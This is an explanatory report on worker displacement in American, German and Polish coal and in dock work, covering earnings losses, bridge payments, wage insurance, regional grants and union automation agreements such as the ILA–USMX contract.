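Coal workers stayed in mining about nine months longer than the comparison group stayed in their own industries, but at reduced pay. They then worked much less in other industries, and earned about 30% less when they did. Those who moved away did no better per year worked than those who stayed. Because workers chose whether to move, this comparison does not prove that relocation is useless, but a moving allowance alone would probably not have closed the gap.

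Colmer and colleagues think the main obstacle was that mining skills are worth little elsewhere. *Trapped or Transferred* (2026), a study of the energy transition, points to another obstacle, the power of a few employers to set pay in many fossil-fuel regions. Some of the lost pay may also have been compensation for dangerous work, as in Britain.

Some of the gap could reflect better prospects for graduates, because 38% of the comparison group had degrees and the adjustments do not include education. The conclusions still hold when the researchers leave out non-coal workers and compare people with longer histories in coal to those with shorter ones.

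### Who stopped working

Pay fell sharply in 2012, but few coal workers left employment at first. The employment gap grew year by year and had not closed by 2021. Older workers lost less in total earnings than younger ones but were more likely to stop working. Workers who had not finished high school lost more than those with more education, and workers in the East lost more than those in the West.

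In the wider group of people who had ever worked mainly in coal, 80% left the industry at some point. For a third of those of working age, the most common status in their years outside coal was having no wages. Only 10% worked mostly in construction and 9% in manufacturing.

Many turned to disability benefit. Coal workers born in 1960 or later received Social Security for 0.2 years more than similar workers, an increase that more than doubled the average. They were all under 60 in 2019, too young for a Social Security retirement pension, so nearly all of this must have been disability benefit or, in a few cases, survivor benefits. Across all ages, the extra Social Security income replaced only about 5% of the lost earnings.

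### Coal counties

In the typical county with a coal mine in 2011, mining provided 16 of every 1,000 jobs. In the most dependent 5% of these counties, it provided at least 227 of every 1,000. When a mine closed there, shops and services lost customers. Research on the 1980s coal bust found that every ten coal jobs lost led to the loss of about 3.5 other local jobs.

Hanson compares the areas hit hardest by coal's decline after 1980 with typical areas, which had almost no coal jobs. Employment rates in the hard-hit areas fell and stayed lower through the 2000s. The gap narrowed in the 2010s even though coal was collapsing again, probably because so many people had left. The population took about two decades to fall substantially, and the loss was greatest among adults under 40. Fewer newcomers arrived too. Kraynak (2025) found the same in *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Demand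 Shocks for Coal Country*, which studied areas where power companies bought less coal. House prices and spending on schools also fell.

These results suggest that a slow decline is not enough to protect a region. American coal employment fell no faster in the 1980s than Britain's had before 1980, when British miners could still transfer to other pits. But some parts of Appalachia lost coal jobs faster than the national rate.

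By 2019, government payments as a share of income had risen by about 40 percentage points more in Hanson's hardest-hit areas than in typical ones. Nearly all of the difference came from Medicare, which covers older and disabled people, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes.

In *Adjusting to the Energy Transition*, Krause (2025) found a much smaller effect for the second collapse in Appalachia. When an area lost coal jobs equal to 1% of its employment between 2011 and 2016, annual payments rose by $94 per resident, including $64 of Medicaid, compared with an average of about $9,600 in the region's coal areas. Hanson's figure covers four decades when young workers left and local earnings fell, so it reflects an ageing population as well as lost mining jobs.

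Neither study found a clear rise in Social Security payments across whole areas, although earlier work found more disability claims after the 1980s bust. The extra claims that appear in individual miners' tax records would be hard to see in regional totals, because Social Security also pays retirement pensions and miners held only about 1% of jobs on average, even in Appalachia's coal areas.

### What the safety net paid for

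Unemployment insurance normally lasts 26 weeks and pays somewhat less than half of the old wage, up to a limit. In January 2020 the weekly maximum ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $823 in Massachusetts. A miner with a salary of $92,000 a year earned about $1,770 a week. Even at the Massachusetts maximum, 26 weeks of benefits would have replaced about a seventh of the average coal worker's lost earnings over eight years.

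Congress extended unemployment benefits to up to 99 weeks during the Great Recession. In ordinary times, extensions depend on a state's unemployment rate, so a collapse in a few mining counties may not trigger one.

Lawhorn, Levin and colleagues (2023) note in *Federal Economic Assistance for Coal Communities* that Congress authorised federal money for the United Mine Workers' pension and health plans, and created a programme for miners disabled by black lung disease. The pension support protected what retired miners had already earned, but it did not replace the wages that a miner laid off at 40 needed for another twenty years. The black lung fund depends partly on a coal tax, and forecasters expected its debt to reach about $15 billion by 2050.

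Stiebris, writing for Harvard Kennedy School about Hanson's paper, argues that safety-net programmes supplemented incomes in coal areas but could not revive their economies. However, benefits replaced only a small part of a miner's lost wages. Most of the extra public money paid for medical treatment, which protects families from large medical bills but does not help them cover other expenses, such as a mortgage.

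The second part fits the record, since local employment stayed low for decades, but this does not show that the benefits kept people out of work. Hanson cites a comparison of neighbouring counties across state borders in 2009–13, which found no sign that longer unemployment benefits reduced employment. We also do not know how much worse local shops and hospitals would have done without the payments, because no comparable coal region went without them.

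### Grants to coal communities

In 2015 the Obama administration launched the POWER Initiative, which gave grants to organisations in places losing coal jobs. It was part of a larger plan that Congress only partly funded. The Appalachian Regional Commission, a federal-state development agency, ran the largest programme and funded projects including broadband, tourism, business support and training.

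By early 2021 the commission had awarded $238 million to 293 projects, according to Morita's *Employment Impacts of the ARC’s POWER Initiative Grants in Coal Communities* (2021). The projects covered 353 of the region's 420 counties, so the grants averaged less than $700,000 per county over about five years. Two related federal programmes had awarded another $115 million to distressed coal areas and $315 million to reclaim abandoned mine land.

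The Appalachian Regional Commission reported that its grants had helped create or keep more than 26,000 jobs. That would be about $9,000 a job, which is suspiciously low. The projects also attracted private investment, and some of the jobs would probably have existed anyway. The commission has since raised its projection to 53,000 jobs as it funded more projects.

Morita's undergraduate paper at Princeton compares 86 counties that received grants with 86 similar counties that did not. Average unemployment fell from 8.8% to 5.0% in the counties with grants and from 8.6% to 4.6% in those without, so the grants had no visible effect on unemployment.

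This is weak evidence that the grants failed. The data end in 2019, when many projects were new, and the method treats large and small grants alike. Morita could not obtain a list of unsuccessful applicants, who would have made a better comparison group. Unemployment is also a poor measure in places where people stop looking for work. But grants this small would have had to be extraordinarily effective to change a county's unemployment rate.

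The federal government later tried to attract clean-energy firms through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which gave a larger tax credit to energy projects in certain areas, including those where coal mines or coal-fired power units had recently closed. By December 2025 the government had cut back the act's support, and the head of the solar company Solar Holler told Mother Jones (2025) that customers were paying the extra cost.

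Larger regional programmes can have lasting effects. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which built dams, roads and power plants in a poor part of Appalachia from 1933, permanently raised manufacturing employment there. But the study Hanson cites found that other parts of the country lost manufacturing jobs as a result. A programme big enough to revive a coalfield might likewise move jobs from elsewhere rather than add to the national total.

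### Retraining miners

GAO's *Economic Adjustment Assistance* (2020), a review by Congress's spending watchdog, gives the example of some former coal miners who trained as electrical utility workers. The training was for a specific trade, like the better Dutch courses. But the example does not show how many trainees found utility jobs or what they earned.

The system that paid for such courses had faults. Officials and training providers in Kentucky and two other states told GAO that some displaced workers did not know about the help or were reluctant to use it. Others needed support while they trained, or struggled to move into a new field. The Department of Labor missed its legal deadline on 9–20% of applications for emergency grants for displaced workers in 2015–18, and some local organisations interrupted services while they waited. The department and the Appalachian Regional Commission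 did not tell each other about projects serving similar workers in the same areas.

Krause found no detectable rise in college enrolment, certificates or degrees in the Appalachian areas that lost the most coal jobs. Students also did not switch away from mining-related courses. Her data omit many short courses, such as those for a lorry driver's licence, so they may miss some miners who retrained. Local colleges' budgets did not grow, which may have limited places, but a shortage of places would not explain why students kept choosing mining courses.

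### What full support would have cost

The Union of Concerned Scientists and the utility workers' union estimated the cost of supporting coal workers who would lose their jobs before 65. They started from the 89,875 people who worked in coal mines and coal-fired power plants in 2019. The estimate assumed that each displaced worker would receive full pay, health cover and pension contributions for five years, plus tuition and help finding a job. Workers' children would also get help with college costs.

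The estimated cost ranges from $33 billion over 25 years to $83 billion over 15 years. The shorter programme costs more partly because fewer workers reach retirement age before their jobs end. The three grant programmes had awarded about $670 million by early 2021, or 2% of the lower estimate. This comparison overstates the gap in total public support because it leaves out unemployment insurance, disability benefit and aid to miners' pensions. The estimate also covers future job losses, whereas much of the grant money went to places that had already lost their mines.

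Both organisations favour generous support, and the upper figure looks high. It comes to about $920,000 per coal worker employed in 2019, twice what the average miner in the tax records would earn in five years. Health cover, pensions and college costs would explain some of the difference.

Five years of full pay might also exceed what many workers lose. In the tax records, people who left coal lost about 1.2 years' pay over the next five years, after adjustment for lasting differences between workers. Some had left voluntarily, and those laid off lost more. Wage insurance would therefore cost much less than full pay for everyone, but it would not help the many former miners who had no wages.

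## German lignite and Polish hard coal: closures still under way

Germany plans to stop burning coal for power by 2038, and Poland plans to close its last hard coal mine by 2049. Miners in both countries therefore have unusually long notice. Most of them still have their jobs, so the evidence on how they will fare is mostly forecasts, plus one study of the first German power stations to close.

### What Germany pays, and to whom

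German power stations burn lignite close to where companies dig it, so closing the plants also closes the mines. A 2020 law set a 2038 deadline for closing the plants, and a later law moved the deadline for Rhineland lignite plants forward to 2030. Lignite output is already falling, and the industry association DEBRIV estimated in *Entwicklung der Braunkohle* (2025) that it would drop by almost 7% in 2025.

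The federal government is paying companies, regions and workers. The power company RWE receives €2.6 billion, the same amount as before the Rhineland deadline was brought forward, according to a Bundestag paper. In November 2025 the European Commission approved €1.75 billion for LEAG, which operates in the east, according to Reuters' *EU Approves $2 Billion Subsidy for German Coal Exit* (2025). Coal regions can receive up to about €41 billion by 2038, according to another Bundestag paper. Bridge payments to older workers could cost about €5 billion between 2020 and 2048 if everyone eligible takes them, according to the Bundestag paper on the 2020 law. About a tenth of the combined total would then go directly to workers.

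An official evaluation by the economic institutes IWH and RWI (2025) found that projects supported by the regional funds were still progressing slowly and that a few districts had received most of the money.

The bridge payment has the same name as the one for hard coal miners, *Anpassungsgeld*, but starts at a later age. According to *Anpassungsgeld* (2024), a guide from the trade-union project Revierwende, workers qualify if they lose their jobs at 58 or older because of a closure under the 2020 law and were working for an affected company on 30 September 2019. They can draw the payment for up to five years, until they can first claim a pension, usually at 63. The amount depends on their pension rights, and collective agreements add to it. The state also pays the pension insurer enough to cancel the usual reduction for retiring early.

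A 40-year-old mechanic whose pit is closing cannot claim any of this. But his company can give him the job of a 58-year-old at another site who leaves on the bridge payment. These swaps help younger workers only while other sites stay open, so at the last closure there will be no job to swap into.

The payments also depend on the budget. In 2025 the government had to authorise extra commitments to keep approving payments in May for people who had already received notice, according to a Bundestag paper.

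### What a lignite miner stands to lose

In *The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization*, Haywood, Janser and Koch (2021) estimated miners' losses using the social security records of almost 147,000 people who had worked in lignite mining or its service firms for at least six months between 1975 and 2017. They estimated how often these people lost jobs, found new ones and retired, then calculated the future income a miner could expect with and without his job. Rud and colleagues, by contrast, matched miners in Britain to similar workers.

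In the model, the value of a coal job, *V*, satisfies

*rV* = *w* − δ(*V* − *B*) − ρ*V*

where *w* is the monthly wage, δ the monthly chance of losing the job, ρ the monthly chance of retiring and *r* the discount rate, set at 5% a year. *B* is the value of being newly unemployed, which includes benefits and expected income from later jobs. The welfare cost of losing the job is *V* − *B*. It measures only money, so it leaves out both the stress of insecure work and the value of free time.

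Coal jobs turned out to be remarkably secure. At the estimated rates, a miner would lose his job once in 36.7 years, compared with once in 6.7 years in the other jobs these people held. Miners who did become unemployed took an average of 3.5 years to find work outside coal, and they started on 27% less pay. The average welfare cost was €155,283 in 2010 prices, or 5.8 years of pay. Haywood and colleagues then recalculated it with better jobs outside coal:

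| Jobs available outside coal | Welfare cost of losing a coal job |
|---|---|
| As they actually were | €155,283 |
| With coal wages | €128,240 |
| With coal job security | €64,800 |
| With both | €3,411 |

Giving displaced workers new jobs as secure as coal jobs would remove 58% of the loss, and matching coal wages would remove 17%. Doing both would remove more than the sum of the two, because a higher wage is worth more in a job that lasts. The first spell of unemployment accounts for the remaining 2%.

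The 2% figure understates the role of unemployment. Insecure jobs are costly largely because they lead to more unemployment, but the calculation counts that cost as a loss of job security. The table's estimate of €3,411 for the first spell of unemployment also looks too low. A miner on the average wage of €2,211 a month who spent a full year on benefits at 60% of his pay would lose about €10,600, roughly three times as much. The model's figure is lower partly because people in it can retire from a job but not from unemployment, so a year out of work delays the rest of a career instead of shortening it. Correcting this would raise the share due to unemployment, though probably not above the share due to insecure work.

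The researchers also estimated losses separately for men of different ages. The average loss was about €148,000 at ages 18–30, €338,000 at 31–49 and €198,000 from 50 onwards. These are averages across groups with different education and local unemployment, so they do not average out to €155,283. Losses were smaller for young miners, who had less pay and security to lose, and for older ones, who had fewer working years left.

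The estimate for the middle group is probably too high. The calculations leave out ageing and retirement for anyone under 50, so a 40-year-old's loss can continue for ever. At a 5% discount rate, a constant annual loss that stops after twenty years is worth about 63% of one that never ends. Miners in their thirties and forties may still lose the most, but the gap between their losses and the older group's is likely to be smaller than these figures suggest.

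The later the closure, the smaller the total loss. Haywood and colleagues estimate it at €4.15 billion for an immediate closure, €2.19 billion for 2030 and €1.45 billion for 2038. Workers would therefore lose about 50% more if closure came in 2030 rather than 2038, although the paper gives the difference as one third.

In this forecast, closing later reduces the loss because miners retire and nobody replaces them. The workforce falls from 10,829 in 2017 to 4,941 in 2030 and 3,163 in 2040. Haywood and colleagues acknowledge that mines cannot avoid hiring altogether, and each young recruit still employed at closure adds to the loss.

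### Paying miners to retire or to change jobs

Lignite miners were already retiring early before the state offered to pay for it. In *Gewinner und Verlierer eines staatlichen Vorruhestands für Braunkohlebeschäftigte*, Haywood, Janser and colleagues (2019) found that more than half of those in the Rhineland and Lusatia, the two largest lignite regions, had retired before 58. Many used a company scheme that let them work full-time for up to five years and then stay at home for the same length of time, receiving about 85% of their old net pay throughout.

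The 2019 paper forecast that a public bridge payment would mostly replace such schemes. Companies would save about €1.7 billion by 2038 and the state would spend about €2.8 billion, but the workforce would shrink barely faster than without the payment. Hard coal was different because the industry was in effect nationalised and the state would have paid for early retirement anyway.

The forecast came before the law and assumed that the state alone would pay 85% of wages. Under the final rules, companies still pay part of the cost through top-ups in collective agreements. A later estimate put lignite mining's share of the €5 billion at €1.6 billion. But if miners would have retired at 58 at their employer's expense anyway, much of the public money still helps the employer.

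Haywood and colleagues propose instead that miners who take lower-paid jobs outside coal receive the whole difference in pay for five years, a generous form of wage insurance. They estimate the cost at about €615 million. PIK's *Coal phase-out could be cheaper than currently implemented in Germany* (2024), the Potsdam climate institute's summary of the published study, compares that with the €1.6 billion for bridge payments.

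A 40-year-old man who has completed an apprenticeship and works in a region with low unemployment would receive €1,638.90 a month if he took a pay cut, based on the average for his group. Over 60 months, that comes to €98,334. In the simulation, 1,682 men like him change jobs, at a total cost of €165 million. Under the bridge payment, he would receive nothing unless he was still in the industry at 58.

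The saving from wage insurance is less impressive per person. The €1.6 billion comes to about €125,000 for each of the 12,909 people counted in lignite mining, while wage insurance would cost about €114,000 for each person who moved. It is cheaper in total largely because fewer people would receive it, and those who stayed until early retirement would still need support from their employer or the state. The stronger argument for wage insurance is that the people who moved would be doing useful work and paying taxes.

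The estimated benefit to workers is also too large. Haywood and colleagues calculate that wage insurance would reduce miners' losses from a 2030 closure by 92%, but they assume that anyone who changes jobs loses nothing. The 40-year-old's €98,334 is 29% of the average loss they estimate for his age group. He would avoid the first spell of unemployment, but after five years he would be on the lower wage, in a job he was more likely to lose. Wage insurance does little about insecurity, which is the largest part of the loss by their own estimates.

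The simulation assumes that miners with jobs would find other work as quickly as unemployed miners do. When Haywood and colleagues halved that rate, the number of people using the scheme fell by only about 15%, because many who did not change jobs in one year found other work later. Both rates are guesses, and American wage insurance programmes are better evidence of how people respond.

If wage insurance succeeds, workers might also leave the mines too soon. In the main simulation, it makes the 2030 workforce 90% smaller than it would otherwise be, leaving fewer than 500 people. Lignite mines meant to supply power stations until 2038 could not run with so few workers, and companies would have to hire replacements. To avoid this, the government could open the scheme to each mine only a year or two before it is due to close, as it does with the bridge payment.

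### What the announcement did

Before the 2020 law, workers in German coal power had several years of warning but no special support. The government opened a debate on the electricity market in late 2014. In 2016 it ordered eight lignite units to leave the market over the next few years, in return for confidential payments to their owners. Another 33 coal units closed between 2014 and 2020 without a support package.

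Triantafyllou (2026), in *Earnings lost in the green transition*, estimated how this affected workers between 2015 and 2019. He compared people who had worked in electricity or coal mining in 2014 with people in other industries, and checked whether the gap between the two groups grew more in districts that relied heavily on coal power. The second comparison removes the effect of changes that affected the electricity industry everywhere.

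Annual earnings fell by 8.6% and days in work by 5.4% relative to the comparison group. Affected workers were 1.2 percentage points more likely to become unemployed. The losses were concentrated in the electricity sector. The estimates for mining were too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a sizeable one. Since most of the mines were still operating, few miners would have lost their jobs yet.

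Workers who kept a job throughout lost less, and their earnings had recovered by 2019. Wages fell most for workers in their thirties, those with less education and recent hires. After a district's first plant closure, daily wages fell by about 5% for workers who left their workplace and about 2% for those who stayed. Leavers mostly found work in the same industry and district, often at firms with more environmental jobs but lower pay.

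The results show that losses occurred despite the warning, but not whether the warning reduced them. To test that, Triantafyllou would have needed data on similar plants that closed without warning. The announcement may even have caused some of the harm, if owners saw no future for coal and closed plants or held down wages sooner. Cheaper wind power or more expensive carbon permits could also have hurt the same plants during this period, and the study's comparison cannot fully separate their effects from those of the policy.

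The warning was also vague. Workers learned that coal power would shrink, but most did not know when their own plant would close. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the benefit of early warning depends on people knowing the date. The later German law comes closer to this because it sets a fixed final deadline. Triantafyllou's study stops at 2019, partly because the energy crisis that began in 2021 brought some coal plants back into use.

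### Poland's agreement to mine until 2049

Coal produced 57% of Poland's electricity in 2024, and the country's miners' unions are powerful. In April 2021, the unions and the government agreed on a timetable that lets mining continue until 2049, according to *Poland reaches union deal on gradual coal mine shutdown plan*. The deal depended on the European Commission approving more public aid to keep mines running.

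Some miners see the deal as a way to gain time. "We are fighting, and we are losing," Krzysztof Stanisławski, a lifelong miner, told a reporter at the Kadra union's headquarters, according to e-mc2.gr's *‘Win by Time’*. Union members had toured Britain's former coalfields to see what might come next.

Poland's parliament added help for individual miners in December 2025, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish parliament approves bill facilitating coal mine closures and compensation for miners* (2025). Companies can now close mines themselves with state money, and workers at companies closing mines can receive tax-free severance of 170,000 zloty, about €40,000. The plan is to close five mines within a decade. The law as published in the official gazette, Dziennik Ustaw, covers closures that begin between January 2026 and the end of 2049.

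A separate €300 million scheme offers workers in Polish lignite mines and coal-fired power stations severance pay, and paid leave for those close to retirement, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Polish coal industry workers to receive EUR 300 million amid closures*. The paid leave works much like a German bridge payment, and the severance pay resembles the lump sums that British miners received in the 1980s.

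Poland's subsidies are supposed to pay for cutting capacity, but they can also keep mines open. The October 2025 version of the bill included rules to stop companies from spending the money mainly on operating costs, MQ World reported, which suggests the government saw a risk that the subsidies would delay closures. The government is also still helping mining companies survive. A law signed by President Karol Nawrocki allows state loans to JSW, the European Union's largest producer of coking coal, which steelmakers use.

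### Does a distant date attract new miners?

A closing date of 2049 almost guarantees a 45-year-old Polish miner work until retirement, provided his own mine is not among the first to close. A man who starts underground at 20 in 2026 will be 43 in 2049, or at most 30 when his mine closes if it is one of the five due to close within a decade. Unless he qualifies for a pension very early, he will have to find other work at about the age when, according to the German estimates, miners have the most to lose.

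Whether young people take that risk depends partly on whether they believe the planned closure date, and Polish politicians have given them reasons to doubt it. On Miners' Day in 2025, while parliament was dealing with the closure bill, opposition leader Jarosław Kaczyński said coal "has a future because it is cheap energy" and urged miners to believe in it, according to Notes from Poland. Nawrocki had campaigned for president on a promise to keep producing cheap power from Polish coal. But the mines could also close sooner than planned if coal loses its customers or a later government stops paying.

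Closing mines still need some recruits, as the Dutch ones did. Companies could limit the harm by hiring older workers or offering fixed-term contracts, and by telling every applicant when the mine will close.

Germany's cut-off date also offers some protection. The bridge payment does not cover workers who joined a lignite company after 30 September 2019, so it gives them no reason to enter the industry. But those who join anyway will have less protection than their older colleagues when the mine closes. The number of people under 30 whom Polish mines have hired since 2021 would be a good measure of whether the long timetable is shrinking the problem or passing it on to younger workers.

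## Dock work and the shipping container: paying workers to accept machines

Dockers lost their jobs while their ports were getting busier, unlike coal miners, who lost theirs as customers turned to other fuels or as mines needed fewer people. Until the 1950s, gangs of men moved most general cargo on and off ships piece by piece. Then shipping lines began packing goods into steel containers, which a crane could lift whole. Because trade kept growing, port employers had savings to share, and dockers could close the ports if they didn't get any.

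### More cargo, fewer dockers

The Port of New York and New Jersey had more than 35,000 dockers in the early 1960s and about 3,200 in 2012, according to the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Annual Report 2011–2012*. Most of the decline had happened by 1979, when about 11,000 dockers and cargo checkers remained.

The Labour politician Michael Meacher told Parliament in 1989 that productivity in Britain's main ports had risen by 700% in twenty years (Hansard). If he was right, each docker was handling as much cargo as eight had before.

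Productivity kept rising long after the switch to containers. Figures in the Pacific Maritime Association's *1996 Annual Report* (1997) imply that Pacific coast ports needed 95 hours of paid work per 1,000 tons of cargo in 1990 and 84 in 1996. Tonnage grew by 19% over those six years, while paid hours grew by only 5%.

These figures overstate the total saving in labour, because workers still had to fill and empty the containers. Much of that work moved to factories and inland warehouses, where other workers did it, often for lower pay.

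### The Pacific coast: money for work rules

On 18 October 1960, the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents port employers, signed an agreement with the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, led by Harry Bridges. Employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund for dockers and cargo clerks. With the $1.5 million they had already set aside, the total was $29 million. In return, the union gave up rules that had required more men, or more handling, than the work needed.

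The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) sets out three main changes:

- **Loads:** The old weight limit on each load lifted by crane now applied only where dockers built the load and worked as before. With new methods or new types of cargo, employers could set the load, within safe limits.
- **Repeated handling:** Goods that arrived on a pallet could go straight to the ship. Employers no longer had to have dockers handle them again on the quay.
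- **Gang sizes:** The minimum gang on a ship fell to eight men, plus a gang boss in ports that used one. Employers had to add four men for loading by hand and two for unloading by hand.

The agreement let employers raise output with machines or better organisation, but not by placing an "onerous workload" on individual dockers. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could cut their payments by up to $13,650 a day.

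The fund paid for benefits such as early retirement, and it guaranteed dockers a minimum number of paid hours a week. The guarantee applied only if new methods had reduced their work, not if trade had slumped. If the money ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion, so dockers bore the risk that machines would spread faster than expected.

Only dockers and clerks who were fully registered in 1960 qualified for the fund. *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, an encyclopaedia article, explains that partly registered "B" men could receive the union's ordinary welfare and holiday benefits but not money from the fund. They also got work only after the fully registered "A" men. As A men retired or left, fewer people had a claim on the fund.

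The deal encouraged mechanisation by removing the rules that had made it less profitable. Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, concluded in 1979 that dockers had largely accepted the machines, partly "because it made the work easier", according to Air Freight News. Fairley had helped negotiate the deal, so he was not a neutral judge. By the early 1970s the union wanted to replace the fund with a guarantee of a full week's work or pay, and to stop further cuts in gang sizes. This suggests that members no longer thought the 1960 terms protected them well enough.

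Pacific employers later bought further rights in much the same way. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*, in 2002 they won the right to introduce modern technology, and in 2008 they won the right to automate. In return, dockers got higher pay and pensions, minimum staffing levels at automated terminals, and the work of maintaining the new machines. The longest-serving dockers will be able to draw a pension of $113,000 a year in 2028.

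### The Atlantic coast: a charge on containers and a guaranteed income

In 1958, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockers' union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, refused to handle containers packed by non-members away from the pier. Two years later, arbitrators ordered New York employers to pay a royalty of 35 cents to $1 a ton on such cargo, depending on how much of the ship was fitted for containers.

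The royalty worked somewhat like the automation taxes in Lehr and Restrepo's model, except that the money went to a fund for dockers rather than to the government. It has also lasted much longer than such a tax should last under their model. ILA ports still collect the 1960 royalty at $1 a ton. Inflation has greatly reduced its value, but the union has won additional royalties since.

In the mid-1960s, New York employers wanted smaller gangs and the union wanted a guaranteed income. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972), they agreed to cut the standard gang from 20 men to 18 in 1966 and 17 in 1967, and to guarantee eligible dockers 1,600 hours of work or pay a year. The next contract, which ended a two-month strike in 1969, raised the guarantee to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week all year.

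Other ports offered less. The figure for the South Atlantic comes from Crenshaw, in *Interpretation No. 248*, a legal opinion for North Carolina officials.

| Port | Guaranteed hours a year | Start |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 2,080 | 1968–71 contract |
| Boston | 2,080 | 1969 |
| Philadelphia | 1,800 | 1969 |
| Baltimore | 1,800 | 1969 |
| Hampton Roads, Virginia | 1,600, then 1,700 | 1969, 1970 |
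| South Atlantic ports | 1,000 | 1973 |

The plan topped up a docker's wages and public benefits to the guaranteed amount, as the federal judge Mahoney explained in a case about it. For example, a New York docker who earned $5 an hour would be guaranteed $10,400 a year. If he earned $6,000 from 1,200 hours of work and drew $1,000 in unemployment benefit, the plan would pay him the remaining $3,400.

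Dockers had to be available for work to keep the guarantee. In Boston, a man who refused work lost one day's guaranteed pay the first time, two days' the second, and up to four days' after that. Time's *More pay for little or no work?* describes how New York dockers checked in at a hiring hall at 7:30 a.m. If there was no work, they could go home by nine to watch television or do a second job.

The guarantee cost $1.7 million a year at first, but costs rose steeply, and in 1984 New York's employers and the ILA agreed to restrict who could claim it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Longshoremen's concessions may slow spiraling shipping costs*. Competition between ports put further pressure on the guarantee. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the East Coast dock strikes*, the head of the Philadelphia employers said that shipping lines chose ports mainly on cost. His group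 had won cuts to the guarantee, and rival ports in Canada and New Hampshire had no such guarantee. New York's later local contract, USMX's *NYSA ILA NY Agreement 2004 2010*, still lists a guaranteed income fund.

The guarantee may have slowed mechanisation somewhat. Until a docker retired, a port that had to pay him whether or not he worked saved little by replacing him with a machine. But New York employers got smaller gangs in return for the guarantee, and the port still lost about nine-tenths of its dockers in fifty years. Air Freight News argues that resistance to automation on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts helped Pacific ports pull ahead. Growing trade with Asia would have favoured Pacific ports anyway, so the effect of the labour rules is hard to isolate.

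Eligibility rules for newcomers varied by port. In Boston, nobody hired after 1 October 1968 could claim the guarantee. In New York, according to the Waterfront Commission, many people joined the industry just before the plan began and could draw pay without working. The commission, which regulated the docks, had long been in conflict with the union, but a generous guarantee does attract people who want to qualify for it. Employers in Baltimore and Hampton Roads limited this by requiring 700 hours of work in earlier contract years.

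### Britain: a register fixed by law

After the Second World War, Parliament created the National Dock Labour Scheme to protect British dockers by making their work more regular. Before then, many dockers did not know from one day to the next whether they would be hired. Under the scheme, only people on an official register could do dock work in the ports it covered. Boards with equal numbers of union and employer members controlled the register.

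Employers could not make registered dockers redundant, even when containers left more dockers than the work required. According to The Spectator (1974), a committee led by Lord Aldington and the union leader Jack Jones had the surplus dockers shared out among employers, who had to pay them as much as working dockers. Taxpayers funded payments to dockers who agreed to leave.

Those payments cost taxpayers over £420 million from the early 1970s to 1989, in 1989 prices, according to Norman Fowler, the employment minister. Another £350 million of public money went to keeping some ports in the scheme open. The number of registered dockers fell from 27,000 to 9,400 in the ten years to 1989. It had already been falling before that, so the £420 million comes to less than £24,000 for each job that disappeared.

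Employers had little reason to economise on severance while taxpayers were paying for it. A Treasury paper published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation records that the government covered all of the severance costs in 1985–86, 75% in 1986–87 and 50% in 1987–88. Another official paper published by the foundation describes a Liverpool employer whose decision to close would leave up to 247 dockers without work. Since nobody could dismiss them, officials expected that the government might have to offer them large payments to leave.

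Meanwhile, traffic grew at ports outside the scheme. Felixstowe had been too small to include in the 1940s, but it became a major container port that competed with London. In 1947, Britain had more than 90,000 dockers, and only about 1,200 of them worked outside the scheme. By 1988, nearly 4,000 of 13,600 did. Companies could avoid the scheme's rules by using these ports, but Felixstowe and Dover were also well placed for Britain's growing trade with Europe.

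Fowler argued that the scheme protected wasteful practices. If Meacher's productivity figure is right, the scheme did not stop mechanisation. Ports in the scheme still handled about 70% of Britain's trade in 1989 with about 70% of its dockers, so on average they handled about as much trade per docker as other ports. This comparison is crude because oil and grain need far fewer dockers per tonne than boxes of mixed goods.

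The government considered ending the scheme gradually by denying its benefits to new dockers and letting the number of registered ones decline, according to a paper at the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. This would have been similar to the attrition that German mines used. Instead, the *Dock Work Act 1989* abolished the scheme outright on 3 July 1989.

Dockers who lost their jobs by early 1991 could receive up to £35,000 if they had at least 15 years' service. The government and the employer each paid half. A miner with 15 years' service would have received £15,000 on the 1984 terms.

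Within three weeks of the scheme's abolition, 2,288 dockers, a quarter of those registered, had lost their jobs or received notice, according to Hansard (1989). Some found dock work with other employers. By January 1992, the number of dockers in the former scheme ports had halved, and some ports reported productivity gains of 50–100%, according to Hansard (1992).

These cuts suggest that the scheme had been delaying the loss of thousands of jobs. The exact number is unclear because the payments may have persuaded some dockers to leave jobs that would have continued. The Bristol Radical History Group, a critic of the abolition, writes that abolishing the scheme let employers replace registered dockers with casual workers. Fowler had told Parliament that casual work was already rare in ports outside the scheme.

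### The 2025 contract

ILA members struck from 1 to 3 October 2024 and ratified a new contract with the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), on 25 February 2025, according to Progressive Railroading's *Longshoremen ratify 6-year contract with USMX* (2025). The contract runs until 30 September 2030 and covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. It raises the top basic wage by 62%, from $39 an hour to $63.

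Article XI of USMX's *Master Contract* contains the automation rules:

| Technology | Rule until September 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment | Not allowed. "Fully-automated" means "devoid of human interaction" |
| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Not allowed |
| New remotely operated cranes in container yards | Allowed, if an ILA member controls the vertical and horizontal movement of cargo to and from ships and lorries. At least one operator per crane when the crane yard is serving both |
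| Rail-mounted yard cranes already in use | May continue with their current staffing |
| Minor technology that does not change jobs or reduce staffing or hours | May skip the approval procedure if union and employer representatives agree |
| Other new technology | Employer and union must first agree on staffing and worker protections, or complete a procedure that can end in arbitration |

The last rule lets the union delay new technology but does not give it an unlimited veto. An employer must notify the union before buying the equipment. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree, and a national committee has another 30 days to settle any remaining issues. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to arbitration within 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days after the arbitration ends. The procedure could therefore take about seven months, plus the arbitration itself. An employer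 that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may stop work.

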